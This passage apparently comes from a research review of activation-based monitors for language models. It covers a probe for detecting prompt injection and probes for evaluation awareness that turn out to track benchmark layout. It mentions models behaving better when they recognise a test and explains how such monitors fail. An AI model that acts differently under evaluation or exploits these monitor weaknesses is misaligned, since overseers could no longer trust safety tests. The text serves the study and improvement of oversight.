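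This argument, like the experiments, concerns single features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning across many features together, and a search for counterexamples is a hard test for any one feature to pass. They also amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B and describe the effects on accuracy as minimal changes or degradations. But for one feature, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so amplifying the feature probably often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. A feature can affect the output this much without representing reasoning.

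### Monitors that respond to wording

A monitor that reads a model's activations has to work on text whose wording its designers don't control. Luo and colleagues tested one for prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction hides in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They had Gemma-2-2B process records of another model's work and trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text. Up to 350 tokens later, the probe's accuracy had fallen towards chance on ordinary SAE features, but slow features still carried a usable signal. Steering along the slow features also shifted Gemma's answer when it was asked whether an injection had occurred. Slow features help to keep track of an injection, but the lasting signal could represent either the malicious intent or just the commanding tone of the text. Testing harmless instructions in the same tone would help distinguish the two.

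The clearest test of whether a monitor responds to wording involves evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will overstate how safe it is. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect when a model recognises a test, mostly by comparing benchmark questions with requests from real users. But benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, which real requests usually lack.

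In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and source of texts independently. One new set contained real requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Another contained opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual conversation. The table gives the percentage of texts that a linear probe in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

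| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue benchmark | Real requests | Real requests as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third sets only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The probe trained in the usual way detected layout. It flagged nearly every request rewritten in the benchmark layout and missed every line from the dialogue benchmark. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and real requests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe responded to structure rather than tone.

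*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second row as recovering a genuine signal of context, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the failure. The test texts came from the same four sets as the training texts, and a linear probe with 4,096 dimensions can easily learn which two of four recognisable sets to call "evaluation". Opening lines from dialogues also contain little that would mark them as a test, as Devbunova partly concedes by calling them a proxy. A stronger experiment would use tests and requests from sources the probe had never seen, in both layouts.

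*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two directions for evaluation awareness are far less alike when built from different phrasings of the concept than when built from one phrasing on separate halves of the data. Even a direction constructed to carry no information about evaluation recovers much of the published scores, because the surface form of the texts largely predicts their labels. The ranking of models also depends on the phrasing, which averaging over several phrasings would correct but adding test items would not.
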